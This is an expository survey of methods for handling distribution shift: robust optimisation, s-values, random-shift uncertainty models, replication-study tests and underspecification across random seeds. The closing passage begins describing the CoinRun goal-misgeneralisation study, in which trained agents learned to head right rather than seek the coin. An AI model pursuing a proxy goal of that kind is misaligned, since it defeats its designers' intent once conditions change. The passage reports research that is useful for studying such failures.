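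The same radius can mean very different things in different sets. For a classifier that gets 5% of its cases wrong under P, the worst-case error rates are:

| Set of distributions | Size | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball | r = 0.1 | 11.9% |
| KL ball | r = 0.1 | 17.3% |
| Worst subpopulation | half of the data | 10% |
| Worst subpopulation | a tenth of the data | 50% |

*DRO* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) presents a software library with many more options. It includes 14 formulations, which combine with nine types of model to give 79 distinct methods.

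### Small-radius DRO measures sensitivity

For a chi-square ball, a short derivation gives the worst case. Write the weight of each example as 1 + u. Weights average to one, so u averages to zero, and the radius limits the average of u² to r. Then

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[(1 + u)ℓ] = E_P[ℓ] + Cov(u, ℓ)

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of u is at most √r. Therefore

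worst-case loss = E_P[ℓ] + √( r · Var_P[ℓ] )

The adversary reaches this limit by making u proportional to how far each example's loss is above or below the mean. The formula is exact when r is small enough that no weight has to go below zero.

In the example with a 5% error rate, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.05 and its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With r = 0.1, the second term is √0.00475, or 0.069, and the worst-case error is about 12%. The adversary produces this error by giving each misclassified case a weight of 2.38 and each correct one a weight of 0.93.

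The standard deviation of the loss is thus the fastest rate at which a reweighting can raise the average loss, with distance measured by √r. In *Worst-case sensitivity*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) gave the rate that name and calculated it for other sets. For a KL ball, it is √2 times the standard deviation. If U caps the weights slightly above one, the rate is the mean loss minus the smallest loss, because the adversary can do no more than drop a few of the best-predicted examples. For a Wasserstein ball, it is the largest increase in loss per unit of distance from any training example to any point it could move to.

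DRO with a small radius is therefore close to ordinary training plus a penalty on one kind of sensitivity, and the choice of U determines which kind. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the same three researchers warn that reducing one kind can increase another. A model trained with DRO can be more fragile than one trained the ordinary way if the real shift belongs to a different set from the one chosen.

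The susceptibilities of the first view are also covariances, but they are taken over many parameter settings and estimate how retraining would change the model under a shift that the researcher specifies. Here the covariance is taken over examples while the model stays fixed, and the shift is in whichever direction does the most damage.

### What robust training does to the straight line

In the two-group example, a tenth of the training examples belong to group B, and ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.5. If the adversary changes group B's share from 0.1 to s, the chi-square distance is (s − 0.1)²/0.09. With r = 0.1, the adversary can raise the share to 0.195. Training with DRO then gives the slope that least squares would give at that share, which is 0.685.

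At r = 0.25, the adversary can reach a share of 0.25 and the slope becomes 0.75. Both groups now have the same squared error, so changing their shares no longer affects the average, and a larger radius makes no further difference.

| Share of group B in Q | Ordinary loss | DRO loss, r = 0.1 | DRO loss, r ≥ 0.25 | Loss after retraining on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.470 | 0.563 | 0.000 |
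| 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.450 |
| 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.554 |
| 0.50 | 1.250 | 0.680 | 0.563 | 0.450 |
| 1.00 | 2.250 | 0.891 | 0.563 | 0.000 |

If nothing shifts, the most robust line has a loss 25% higher than the ordinary line. If Q consists entirely of group B, the robust line's loss is a quarter of the ordinary line's. DRO fitted the robust line without any data from Q. But if group B becomes rarer, the robust line is worse than the ordinary line, and the gap is widest when group B disappears. DRO always gives more weight to the examples that the model predicts badly, but a real shift may make those examples rarer.

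### How small a reweighting overturns a conclusion

DRO fixes the size of the shift and looks for the worst result. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, reverse this by fixing the result and looking for the smallest shift that produces it. Suppose an analyst concludes that some quantity θ is positive, such as the average benefit of a treatment. The s-value is

s = the largest value of exp(−KL(Q, P)) over all Q with θ(Q) = 0

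An s-value near 1 means that a slight reweighting could overturn the conclusion. At 0, no reweighting could. If θ is the mean of some quantity Z, this search over distributions reduces to a search over a single number λ:

s = min over λ of E_P[ exp(λZ) ]

The nearest distribution that overturns the conclusion gives each example a weight proportional to exp(λZ), at the best value of λ.

Suppose a company compares a new model with an old one on the test cases where exactly one of them is right. Let Z be +1 where the new model is right and −1 where the old one is. If the new model wins 60% of these cases, the minimum of 0.6e^λ + 0.4e^(−λ) over λ is 2√(0.6 × 0.4), so s = 0.98, and a barely noticeable change in the mix of cases would erase the advantage. If it wins 90%, s = 0.6, and erasing the advantage would take a larger change.

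Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the threshold should depend on how large the expected shifts are. A nine-to-one advantage only just meets their suggested threshold, and more test cases wouldn't change this. If the new model kept its advantage, more cases would shrink a p-value toward zero, but the s-value would settle at 0.98 or 0.6 because it measures uncertainty about the population, not from sampling.

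They also apply the measure to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 that look very different when plotted but have nearly identical regression lines. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value about 0.002 in all four, while the s-values range from 0 to 0.63. The dataset with the highest s-value follows a curve that rises, flattens out and starts to fall. Dropping its four points with the smallest inputs brings the slope almost exactly to zero.

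An s-value of 0 can be misleading, though. In one of the datasets that gets this score, ten of the eleven points share the same input and the eleventh lies far to the right, so the slope depends entirely on that one observation. Every reweighting still gives an upward slope, because the eleventh point is higher than all the others. Another observation at the eleventh point's input could overturn the conclusion, but reweighting can't add new observations.

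The general s-value can also be too pessimistic because it lets everything about the population change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define directional versions, in which only the distribution of a chosen variable, such as age, changes and everything else keeps its old relation to that variable. If a conclusion is sensitive to age, an analyst can find the average age in the new setting and update the estimate, which can be much cheaper than collecting a new dataset.

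### When the worst case returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found a serious problem with DRO over reweightings in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* For a classifier with error rate e, the chi-square formula becomes

worst-case error = e + √( r · e(1 − e) )

This formula depends on the classifier only through e, and the worst-case error rises with e until it reaches 100%. A classifier with 5% error has a worst case of 11.9%, and one with 6% error has a worst case of 13.5%. So as long as the worst-case error is below 100%, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest ordinary error. Hu and colleagues proved this for a family of sets that includes chi-square and KL balls.

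Suppose two diagnostic models are each wrong for 5% of patients. The first has the same error rate at every age. The second makes all its errors among patients over 80, who are a tenth of the population, so it misdiagnoses half of them. An aging population would raise only the second model's error rate, yet both models have the same worst case, because the adversary puts extra weight directly on the misclassified patients, whatever their age. It is hard to think of a real shift that would target a model's mistakes so precisely.

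In practice, developers train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't solve the problem. If the model can represent any function and training data is unlimited, DRO with the common substitutes has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for P. With more limited models that output a single number, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. A steeper loss penalizes badly misclassified examples more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers and wrong labels, but the goal of training is still the lowest error rate under P.

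Regression is different, because developers usually care about the same squared error in training and in use. In the straight-line example, DRO changed the model and reduced the loss that mattered. However, DRO is still sensitive to outliers.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary. The developer sorts the training examples into groups, and the adversary can change the size of each group but can't favor some examples within it. The formula then uses the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. In the diagnostic example, with patients grouped by age and r = 0.1, the first model's worst case falls to 5%, while the second's is 9.7%. Group DRO, which researchers have used with deep networks, also relies on labeled groups.

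They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, assuming that either the frequencies of the classes or those of subcategories within them would change. They measured each method's error under the worst such change, in 12 comparisons. Unrestricted DRO did worse than ordinary training in nine of these, and the grouped version did better than ordinary training in 11. In the census dataset Adult, where the classes were the groups, the results were:

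| Method | Ordinary error | Error under the worst change in class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Unrestricted DRO | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Grouped DRO | 18.7% | 19.1% |

Ordinary error sometimes rose much more. In a letter-recognition task with subcategories, grouped DRO cut the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but nearly doubled the ordinary error, from 17.5% to 34.2%. The test also used the same set of shifts as the training, which favors the grouped method. A developer who doesn't know Q would have to guess which groups will grow or shrink, and DRO was appealing because it seemed to make such guesses unnecessary.

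The worst reweighting also depends on what counts as a loss. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, describe an emergency room that must ration a treatment between two types of patient. The first type's outcomes are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the treatment. The second type is easier to predict, but their needs vary a lot. An adversary who maximizes prediction error fills the emergency room with the first type, even though almost any decision would be fine for them and the second type makes rationing harder. In real allocation data, Ren and colleagues found that the worst shift by one measure of loss was often far from the worst by another.

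### The radius and the charge of excess caution

Data from P can't show how far away Q is. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose a setting, doesn't help because the held-out examples also come from P.

Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by shrinking the radius as the sample grows. If r = 1/n for n examples, the penalty in the chi-square formula is √(Var/n), one standard error of the average loss. This penalty is a reasonable guard against overfitting, but the radius is tiny compared with a real shift. For 10,000 examples the radius is 0.0001, whereas in the two-group example a target with equal shares of both groups is at a distance of 1.78.

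Some researchers instead make U large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues object that the confidence level has no particular connection to good performance. They cite examples in which the usual levels led to poor performance on new data.

Critics also say DRO is too conservative because it prepares for a worst case that may never come. Gotoh and colleagues reply that the critics look only at average loss and ignore the reduction in sensitivity that comes with accepting a higher loss. They recommend plotting average loss against sensitivity for a range of radii, then choosing a radius where a small increase in average loss brings a large reduction in sensitivity.

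The two-group example has such a point at r = 0.1. Going from r = 0 to r = 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.062 and cuts its standard deviation from 0.600 to 0.126. Going on to r = 0.25 raises the average loss by another 0.051 and removes only the remaining 0.126. A developer can use the plot to see where a small increase in average loss brings a large drop in standard deviation, but not to tell how much protection the coming shift will require.

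Cai, Jiang and Li (2024) take this criticism further in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*. They argue that if Q can be anything, we can learn nothing useful about it from the training data. To avoid excess caution, they assume a structure such as covariate shift, estimate the density ratio from unlabeled target data and reweight accordingly. This is sensible when such data exists, but Q is then no longer unknown.

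Until recently, most guarantees for DRO covered either new data from P or the worst case over U. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the loss under the actual target. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, when Q lies at distance d from P, their bound can be written as

excess loss under Q ≤ L · max(d − r, 0) + penalty(r) + gap + sampling error

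The excess loss is how far the model's loss on Q is above the lowest loss any model could achieve on Q. L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. The penalty is how much the loss of the best model for P can rise within the ball. The gap is the difference between the lowest achievable losses under P and Q, and it doesn't depend on the method. Ordinary training has a similar bound, with L · d in place of the first two terms.

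A larger radius shrinks the first term and increases the penalty, so a radius that is too small or too large can hurt. The penalty is at most L · r, so apart from sampling error, DRO's bound is at least as good as the bound for ordinary training for any radius up to d. But a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss. In the simple example Li and colleagues use to illustrate their theory, DRO makes the same decision as ordinary training for every radius below 1, so its loss is the same.

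Something similar happens in a standard inventory problem, where a shop must order stock before it knows the demand. Gotoh and colleagues show that the fastest possible rise in cost is the same for every sensible order. The penalty is therefore constant, and Wasserstein DRO gives the ordinary order over a wide range of radii.

To get useful protection, Li and colleagues restricted the set to normal distributions with shifted means. They simulated a shop with two products, set the radius to the true size of the shift and drew 500 random shift directions. DRO stocked more of the product whose shortages cost more. This helped when demand for that product rose, but hurt in some other directions. As the shifts got larger, the overall results moved in DRO's favor.

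Too large a radius hurt performance in a second simulation, where ten stores could order cheaply in advance or expensively in an emergency. When advance orders were cheapest and the assumed shift was larger than the real one, DRO overstocked and did substantially worse than ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that DRO is most suitable when someone knows the size of the shift but not its direction. In their analysis, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. The developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method limits how quickly the loss can exceed that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution.

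### Results on shifted data

DRO does well in some artificial tests. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports results on a least-squares problem in which one uncertain number ξ affects the loss. The test range for ξ started at −0.5 to 0.5 and gradually widened to −5.5 to 5.5. All the robust methods had a much lower loss than ordinary training. This is partly because the loss is quadratic in ξ, so a solution that reacts less to small changes in ξ also tends to do better far outside the original range. Real problems may not have this structure.

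The broadest test on real shifts is much less favorable. The benchmark *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2026) compared 45 methods, including ordinary training and many forms of DRO, using eight tabular datasets, 172 pairs of training and target distributions and 90,000 method configurations. The robust methods did no better than the ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning affected performance more than the choice of U or its radius.

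This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which limit the loss under the worst distribution in U, not a typical one. Like the robust line in the two-group example, a robust model gives up some accuracy on P and gains only if the shift goes toward examples it would otherwise predict badly. Most of the shifts in the benchmark were also mainly conditional, and reweighting can reproduce such a change only if the new outcomes already occur in the training data. For tabular data, a developer with limited time would probably gain more from comparing types of model than from refining U.

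## Third view: treat real shifts as random reweightings

Few real shifts target a model's mistakes as precisely as the adversary in DRO does. Patients at a second hospital differ from those at the first because of its neighborhood, its referral habits, how its staff fill in forms and many other causes, most of them unrelated to the model's mistakes. People who hold the third view treat the combined effect of these causes as noise in the distribution itself, which makes some kinds of case slightly more common and others slightly rarer in ways nobody can predict.

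The statistician Dominik Rothenhäusler and several co-authors have developed this idea into a theory. In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) call the resulting uncertainty "distributional uncertainty" to distinguish it from the sampling uncertainty that ordinary error bars describe. Their random-shift model predicts how far a result is likely to move in a new setting, but not in which direction.

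### One number for the whole shift

To build a random target distribution Q, divide P into m cells of equal probability. Draw a positive random weight W for each cell, independently and from the same distribution, then rescale the weights so that they average one. Let f be any number that each example has, such as a fixed model's loss on it. Write f_k for its average in cell k and f̄ for its average over all of P. Then

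E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = Σ W_k (f_k − f̄) / Σ W_k

The deviations f_k − f̄ add up to zero, so subtracting the mean of W from every weight leaves the numerator unchanged. That makes it a sum of m independent terms with mean zero, and its variance is Var(W) · Σ(f_k − f̄)². If the cells are small enough, this is close to Var(W) · m · Var_P(f). The denominator is close to m · E[W]. Dividing gives

variance of E_Q[f] across random Qs ≈ δ² · Var_P(f), where δ² = Var(W) / (m · E[W]²)

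The shift strength δ doesn't depend on f, so one number describes how much the shift disturbs every average. The change in each average is a sum of many small independent terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve around zero.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the variance formula does not require cells. For continuous data, it holds exactly for every f with a finite variance if any two events with the same probability under P have equally variable probabilities under Q, and if very rare events change very little. The result depends mostly on the first assumption, symmetry. If patients over 80 make up a tenth of the patients, symmetry implies that a new setting is no more likely to disturb their share than the share of any other tenth.

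The formula also works in reverse, when the data come from the perturbed distribution and the analyst cares about the original one. This is how Jeong and Rothenhäusler set up the problem. With n examples, the variance of a sample average around the value the analyst wants is

(1/n + δ² − δ²/n) · Var_P(f)

which is the textbook variance multiplied by 1 + nδ² − δ². For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 101, so the true standard error is ten times the reported one. More examples from the same source hardly help, because the δ² term stays the same. The spread within the sample gives no warning either, since a small perturbation hardly changes it. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes a simulation of 1,000 repeated studies in which ordinary p-values were invalid for this reason, along with an R package, calinf, that computes corrected ones.

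The same rule applies to estimates other than averages if we use the influence function, which gives the first-order effect of each example's weight on the estimate. An estimate's standard deviation across random settings is δ times the standard deviation of its influence function. In the two-group example, an example's influence on the slope is −0.28 in group A and 2.5 in group B, which gives a standard deviation of 0.83. At δ = 0.1, the slope should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.083. A direct calculation gives the same result, because group B's share has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.03, and the slope changes by 2.78 per unit of share.

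### Which of two results will move

Suppose a developer tests two changes to a model on the same 10,000 cases, and both lower the average loss. The shift strength is 0.1.

| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in loss | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation across cases | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary standard error | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Standard deviation across settings | 0.10 | 0.02 |
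| Reduction divided by the line above | 2 | 5 |

The first change has the larger benefit, but it also has about a 2% chance of raising the loss in a new setting, while the second has less than a one-in-a-million chance. Both results look safe by the ordinary standard error. Doubling δ would double both spreads, so the developer can rank the two results from the data at hand, without knowing δ.

An adversary limited to a small chi-square ball, as in the second view, would produce the same ranking, because the damage it can do is also proportional to the standard deviation across cases. (The s-value gives nearly the same ranking too when the benefits are small compared with this standard deviation.) The two views differ in the size of the change. With m cells, the worst-case change is √m times as large as the typical random change at the same chi-square distance. For the classifier with a 5%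 error rate, the worst shift at a distance of 0.1 raises the error rate by 6.9 percentage points, to 11.9%. A random shift at the same distance, spread over 1,000 cells, has δ = 0.01 and typically moves the error rate by 0.2 percentage points.

### Estimating the shift strength

A sample from a perturbed distribution looks like an ordinary sample from some other distribution, so the analyst can't infer δ from a single average from one source without something to compare it with.

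If the inputs are available in both settings, their averages can provide the comparison. Take the difference between the two averages of a variable, divide by its standard deviation and square the result. Under the random-shift model, the expected value is

1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²

where n_P and n_Q are the two sample sizes. Averaging over several uncorrelated variables and subtracting the first two terms gives an estimate of δ². Suppose that two hospitals each have 10,000 patients on record, and that five variables differ between them by 0.05, −0.12, 0.08, 0.15 and −0.09 standard deviations. The average square is 0.0108, sampling accounts for 0.0002 of it, and δ comes to about 0.10.

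Five variables give only a rough estimate of δ, however. The 95% confidence interval in this example runs from 0.06 to 0.25, and at the upper end the first change in the table would have a spread larger than its benefit. Fifty uncorrelated variables with the same average square would narrow the interval to between 0.09 and 0.13. Patient records contain plenty of variables, but many are correlated and so add less information than the same number of uncorrelated ones would.

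Jeong and Rothenhäusler's own method needs only one dataset. The analyst estimates the same quantity in several ways, for example by regressions that adjust for different sets of variables. If the estimates differ by more than sampling can explain, the excess variation reflects δ. For K uncorrelated estimates with equal variances, the resulting interval is the ordinary t-interval for a mean, with the K estimates in place of observations. A more general version first transforms correlated estimates, then weights the estimates by their precision.

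This requires all the methods to have the same correct answer under the unperturbed distribution. In simulations with eight regressions, the corrected intervals contained the true value much more often than the ordinary ones. When one of the eight left out a variable it should have adjusted for, the method overestimated δ and made the intervals too wide. When methods are nearly identical, their agreement adds little information and the calculation becomes unstable.

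Jeong and Rothenhäusler also applied the method to records of 649 Portuguese students, ranking seven factors by their effect on final grades. They repeatedly split the students into two random halves and compared the rankings. When they combined ten regressions in each half, both halves gave the same top factor 21% of the time. With one randomly chosen regression per half, the top factors matched 10% of the time, slightly less than the 14% expected by chance. The gain is modest, and comparing random halves of one dataset doesn't test a forecast for a new setting.

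### The test on two replication projects

The best evidence for the random-shift model comes from *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025), which used two projects where many laboratories ran the same social-science experiments. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgment on 29 populations. Its organizers invited laboratories with access to people for whom the organizers expected the original findings to hold. Many Labs 1 took volunteers at 36 sites and repeated classic and newer experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently depending on whether a question mentions gains or losses. Together the projects supplied 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

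For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites, treated one as the source and the other as the target, and hid the target's outcomes but not its participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then built a 95% prediction interval for the target site's result and checked whether it contained the reported result.

Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target's result too rarely. Reweighting the source participants to match the target's characteristics didn't fix this. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the target's result, and their intervals sometimes contained it even less often than the unadjusted ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues don't report what share of the differences between sites participants' characteristics explain, but they cite Lu and co-authors'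 (2023) analysis of welfare-to-work experiments, in which changes in these characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences.

The covariates were still useful because the size of the covariate shift indicated the size of the part it couldn't explain. Jin and colleagues measured the covariate shift as the root mean square of the standardized differences in averages, as in the hospital example but without subtracting the sampling terms. For the conditional shift, they divided the difference in results that remained after adjustment by the standard deviation of the variation the covariates left unexplained.

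The conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift. It also tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger, as in comparisons between American and foreign sites. The pattern became clear only after this rescaling. If age has little to do with the outcome, it may differ a lot between two sites and hardly affect the result. Without rescaling, the covariate shift then looks negligible and the conditional shift dominant.

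This leads to a simple interval. Start from the adjusted estimate, and go up and down by the covariate shift times the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. If the covariate shift is 0.1 and that standard deviation is 2, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.2. These were the results:

| Prediction interval | Information used beyond the source data | Contained the target's result | Width |
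|---|---|---|---|
| No shift assumed | None | Too rarely | — |
| Covariate adjustment only | Target covariates | Too rarely | — |
| Conditional shift at most equal to covariate shift | Target covariates | At least 95% of the time for most hypotheses | Much narrower than worst case |
| Ratio of the two shifts learned from other hypotheses | Target covariates and earlier experiments at the same sites | Close to 95% | Near the best achievable by this method |
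| Worst case within a KL ball | Radius set from measured shifts | At least 95% | Very wide |

In the test without earlier experiments, the worst-case method set its radius from the shifts measured between all the sites, including shifts in outcomes. Even with this information, which a real analyst wouldn't have, its intervals were much wider than those from the simple rule.

The theory supports the simple rule less strongly than the data do. If the random-shift model held exactly, with many covariates and a fully perturbed outcome, the ratio of the conditional shift to the covariate shift would follow a standard normal distribution and lie between −1 and 1 only 68% of the time. In experiments, the ratio falls in that range more often because some of the variation comes from the random assignment of treatments, which doesn't shift between sites. Jin and colleagues suggest 0.75 times a normal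 quantile as a reasonable limit for the ratio, which at 95% would be 1.47 instead of 1. The simple rule's high coverage is therefore mainly an empirical finding about these projects, and we shouldn't count on the same percentage elsewhere.

### Shifts that are not random

Jin and colleagues restrict their interpretation to settings like these, where every site tries to do the same thing and fails in small, unplanned ways. The random-shift model may not hold if one site recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people, because that difference comes from a decision rather than from many small accidents.

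In the two-group example, a shift in one direction can make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose δ, estimated from the other variables, is 0.1, but group B's share rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Under the random-shift model, the share has a standard deviation of 0.03, so this change is 13 standard deviations. The model forecasts a slope of 0.5, give or take 0.08, but retraining gives 0.9. If the developer recorded group membership, its shift would stand out from those of the other variables, but if the groups differ in something nobody recorded, the developer may have no way to notice the problem.

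The method also fails when researchers deliberately match the settings. If they recruit participants so that every site has the same mix of ages and incomes, the measured covariate shift is zero no matter how much the sites differ in unrecorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues recommend a worst-case analysis in that situation.

The opposite error, making intervals too wide, is less dangerous. They repeated their tests on data covering four hypotheses, from 13 panels of participants that other researchers had deliberately chosen to be diverse. The conditional shift was again mostly smaller than the covariate shift, this time by a wider margin. The simple intervals reached the target coverage but were wider than necessary. This is probably because researchers who want diversity choose sites that differ in visible ways, which increases the covariate shift more than the conditional shift.

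*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) addresses such mixtures by splitting the shift into a deterministic part and a random part. Its weights are meant to correct for the deterministic part while limiting the extra variance from the random part. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) relaxes the symmetry assumption in another way. In its example of flight delays, the schedule fixes how often each route appears, but a snowstorm in Chicago delays all flights to and from the city and leaves flights elsewhere largely unaffected. The paper therefore uses two numbers, one for the size of the random changes in outcomes and one for how strongly those changes depend on each other across inputs. It still assumes that the changes average to zero.

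None of this helps when the shift brings inputs outside the support of the training data. In the earlier model y = wx + vz, z is always zero in training, so the forecast includes no uncertainty about v, however wrong v is.

### From experiments to prediction models

A fixed model's accuracy is also an average, so the same formula applies to it. In the census example, the model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, so the standard deviation for a single person is 0.46. At δ = 0.1, accuracy should vary between states by about 4.6 percentage points, and the nine-point drop in Maryland would be about two standard deviations.

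If Maryland is a random perturbation of West Virginia, a nine-point rise would have been as likely as the drop. The two are no longer equally likely if both states are random perturbations of some broader population. Training then fits some of West Virginia's chance features, which Maryland doesn't share, so the loss is higher in Maryland on average. This is ordinary overfitting with δ² in place of 1/n. For a correctly specified model with d parameters, trained with log loss on plenty of data, the expected rise is about dδ². With 20 parameters and δ = 0.1, the expected rise is about 0.2, and collecting data from more people in West Virginia wouldn't reduce it.

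*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) makes the source a random reweighting of the target, with changes in both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. It adopts the random-shift model after a diagnostic check suggests that differences between source and target are roughly bell-shaped but more spread out than sampling alone would make them. In the notation used here, their variance exceeds the sampling variance by a factor of

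1 + δ² / (1/n_P + 1/n_Q)

With δ = 0.1 and 100 examples from each distribution, the factor is 1.5, so an analyst who ignored the shift would be only slightly overconfident. The factor rises to 51 with 10,000 examples from each distribution.

Other extensions use the random-shift model to choose or combine training data. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) considers a team that has data from California in 2015 and wants to predict cardiovascular disease risk. It treats each possible source as a random reweighting of one fixed distribution and derives a coefficient for deciding which source to collect next. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the model to data gathered over time. The random weights can follow a time series, so a kind of case that is unusually common in one period can remain common in the next.

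## Fourth view: reweightings cannot reveal the behavior that matters

Influence functions, DRO over reweightings and the random-shift model all work with examples the developer already has. Skeptics object that this leaves out the cases developers worry about most, in which a model receives inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the training data don't determine what the model does with such inputs, reweighting the data won't determine it either. Skeptics add that training could have produced many other models that fit the data equally well, and that a derivative taken at one model describes only models close to it.

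### Inputs that no weight can reach

If training example i has weight ρ_i, training minimizes

Σ ρ_i · ℓ( f_w(x_i), y_i )

where f_w(x_i) is the model's output on input x_i. The sum depends on the model only through its outputs on training inputs. Two models that agree on all of those inputs therefore have the same loss under every choice of weights, and no reweighting gives a reason to prefer one of them.

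Reweighting can still change a model's outputs on inputs outside the training data, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. In the earlier model y = wx + vz, giving group B more weight raises w, which raises the prediction at x = 3 and z = 1. But the size of the rise doesn't depend on v, and the training data contains no correct answer to compare the prediction with.

*Structural Inference* avoids this problem by assuming that every combination of input and outcome has positive probability under P. That is defensible for text, where almost any string could appear somewhere, but real datasets are finite, and reweighting affects only the examples they contain. A training set of a billion examples has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a particular input whose probability is one in a trillion.

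*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple epidemic model to show how much the data can leave undetermined. The model has a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 1.2 per day with D = 1 day both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Weighting some of the early days more heavily doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both fit all of those days. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

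### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which equally accurate models behave differently elsewhere, from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong behavior improves accuracy on P. In one example of the familiar failure, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so we would expect every well-trained model to use them and to fail in the same way without them. If a training procedure is underspecified, the models it produces should fail in different ways.

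To test for this, they retrained models while changing little except the random seed, which determines random elements of training such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier, 30 times from one pretrained version, varying how they initialized the fine-tuning. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

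| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

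The spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its rank on the corrupted ones.

But these differences are small compared with the drop in accuracy that all the copies share. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and a typical copy was within two or three points of that average. One copy's accuracy on pixelated photographs was therefore a good guide to the others'. The copies differed more on individual images. Two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

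A medical example comes closer to the support argument. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. They compared predicted risks with actual frequencies for two of the copies and found nearly identical results on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different results on the new one. The two copies would therefore have looked alike under any weighting of the familiar cameras. By contrast, when the researchers split ordinary test data for a skin-condition model by skin type, chance could explain most of the extra variation among copies. Only one of the four skin types showed signs of a real difference.

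The language results show larger differences in behavior. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. For many professions, they then tested whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models had learned the stereotype much more strongly than others, but this difference was almost undetectable from their ordinary test scores.

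Seed differences also make derivatives harder to check. Suppose a derivative predicts that a small reweighting will raise accuracy on pixelated photographs by one point. The difference in this accuracy between two independently trained ResNet-50s has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Measuring the change with a standard error of half a point would take about 46 copies trained with the old data weights and 46 with the new ones.

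### The coin at the end of the level

Comparing seeds can also miss underspecification entirely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to collect more reward, and the only reward in this game was for reaching a coin. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. The coin was at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

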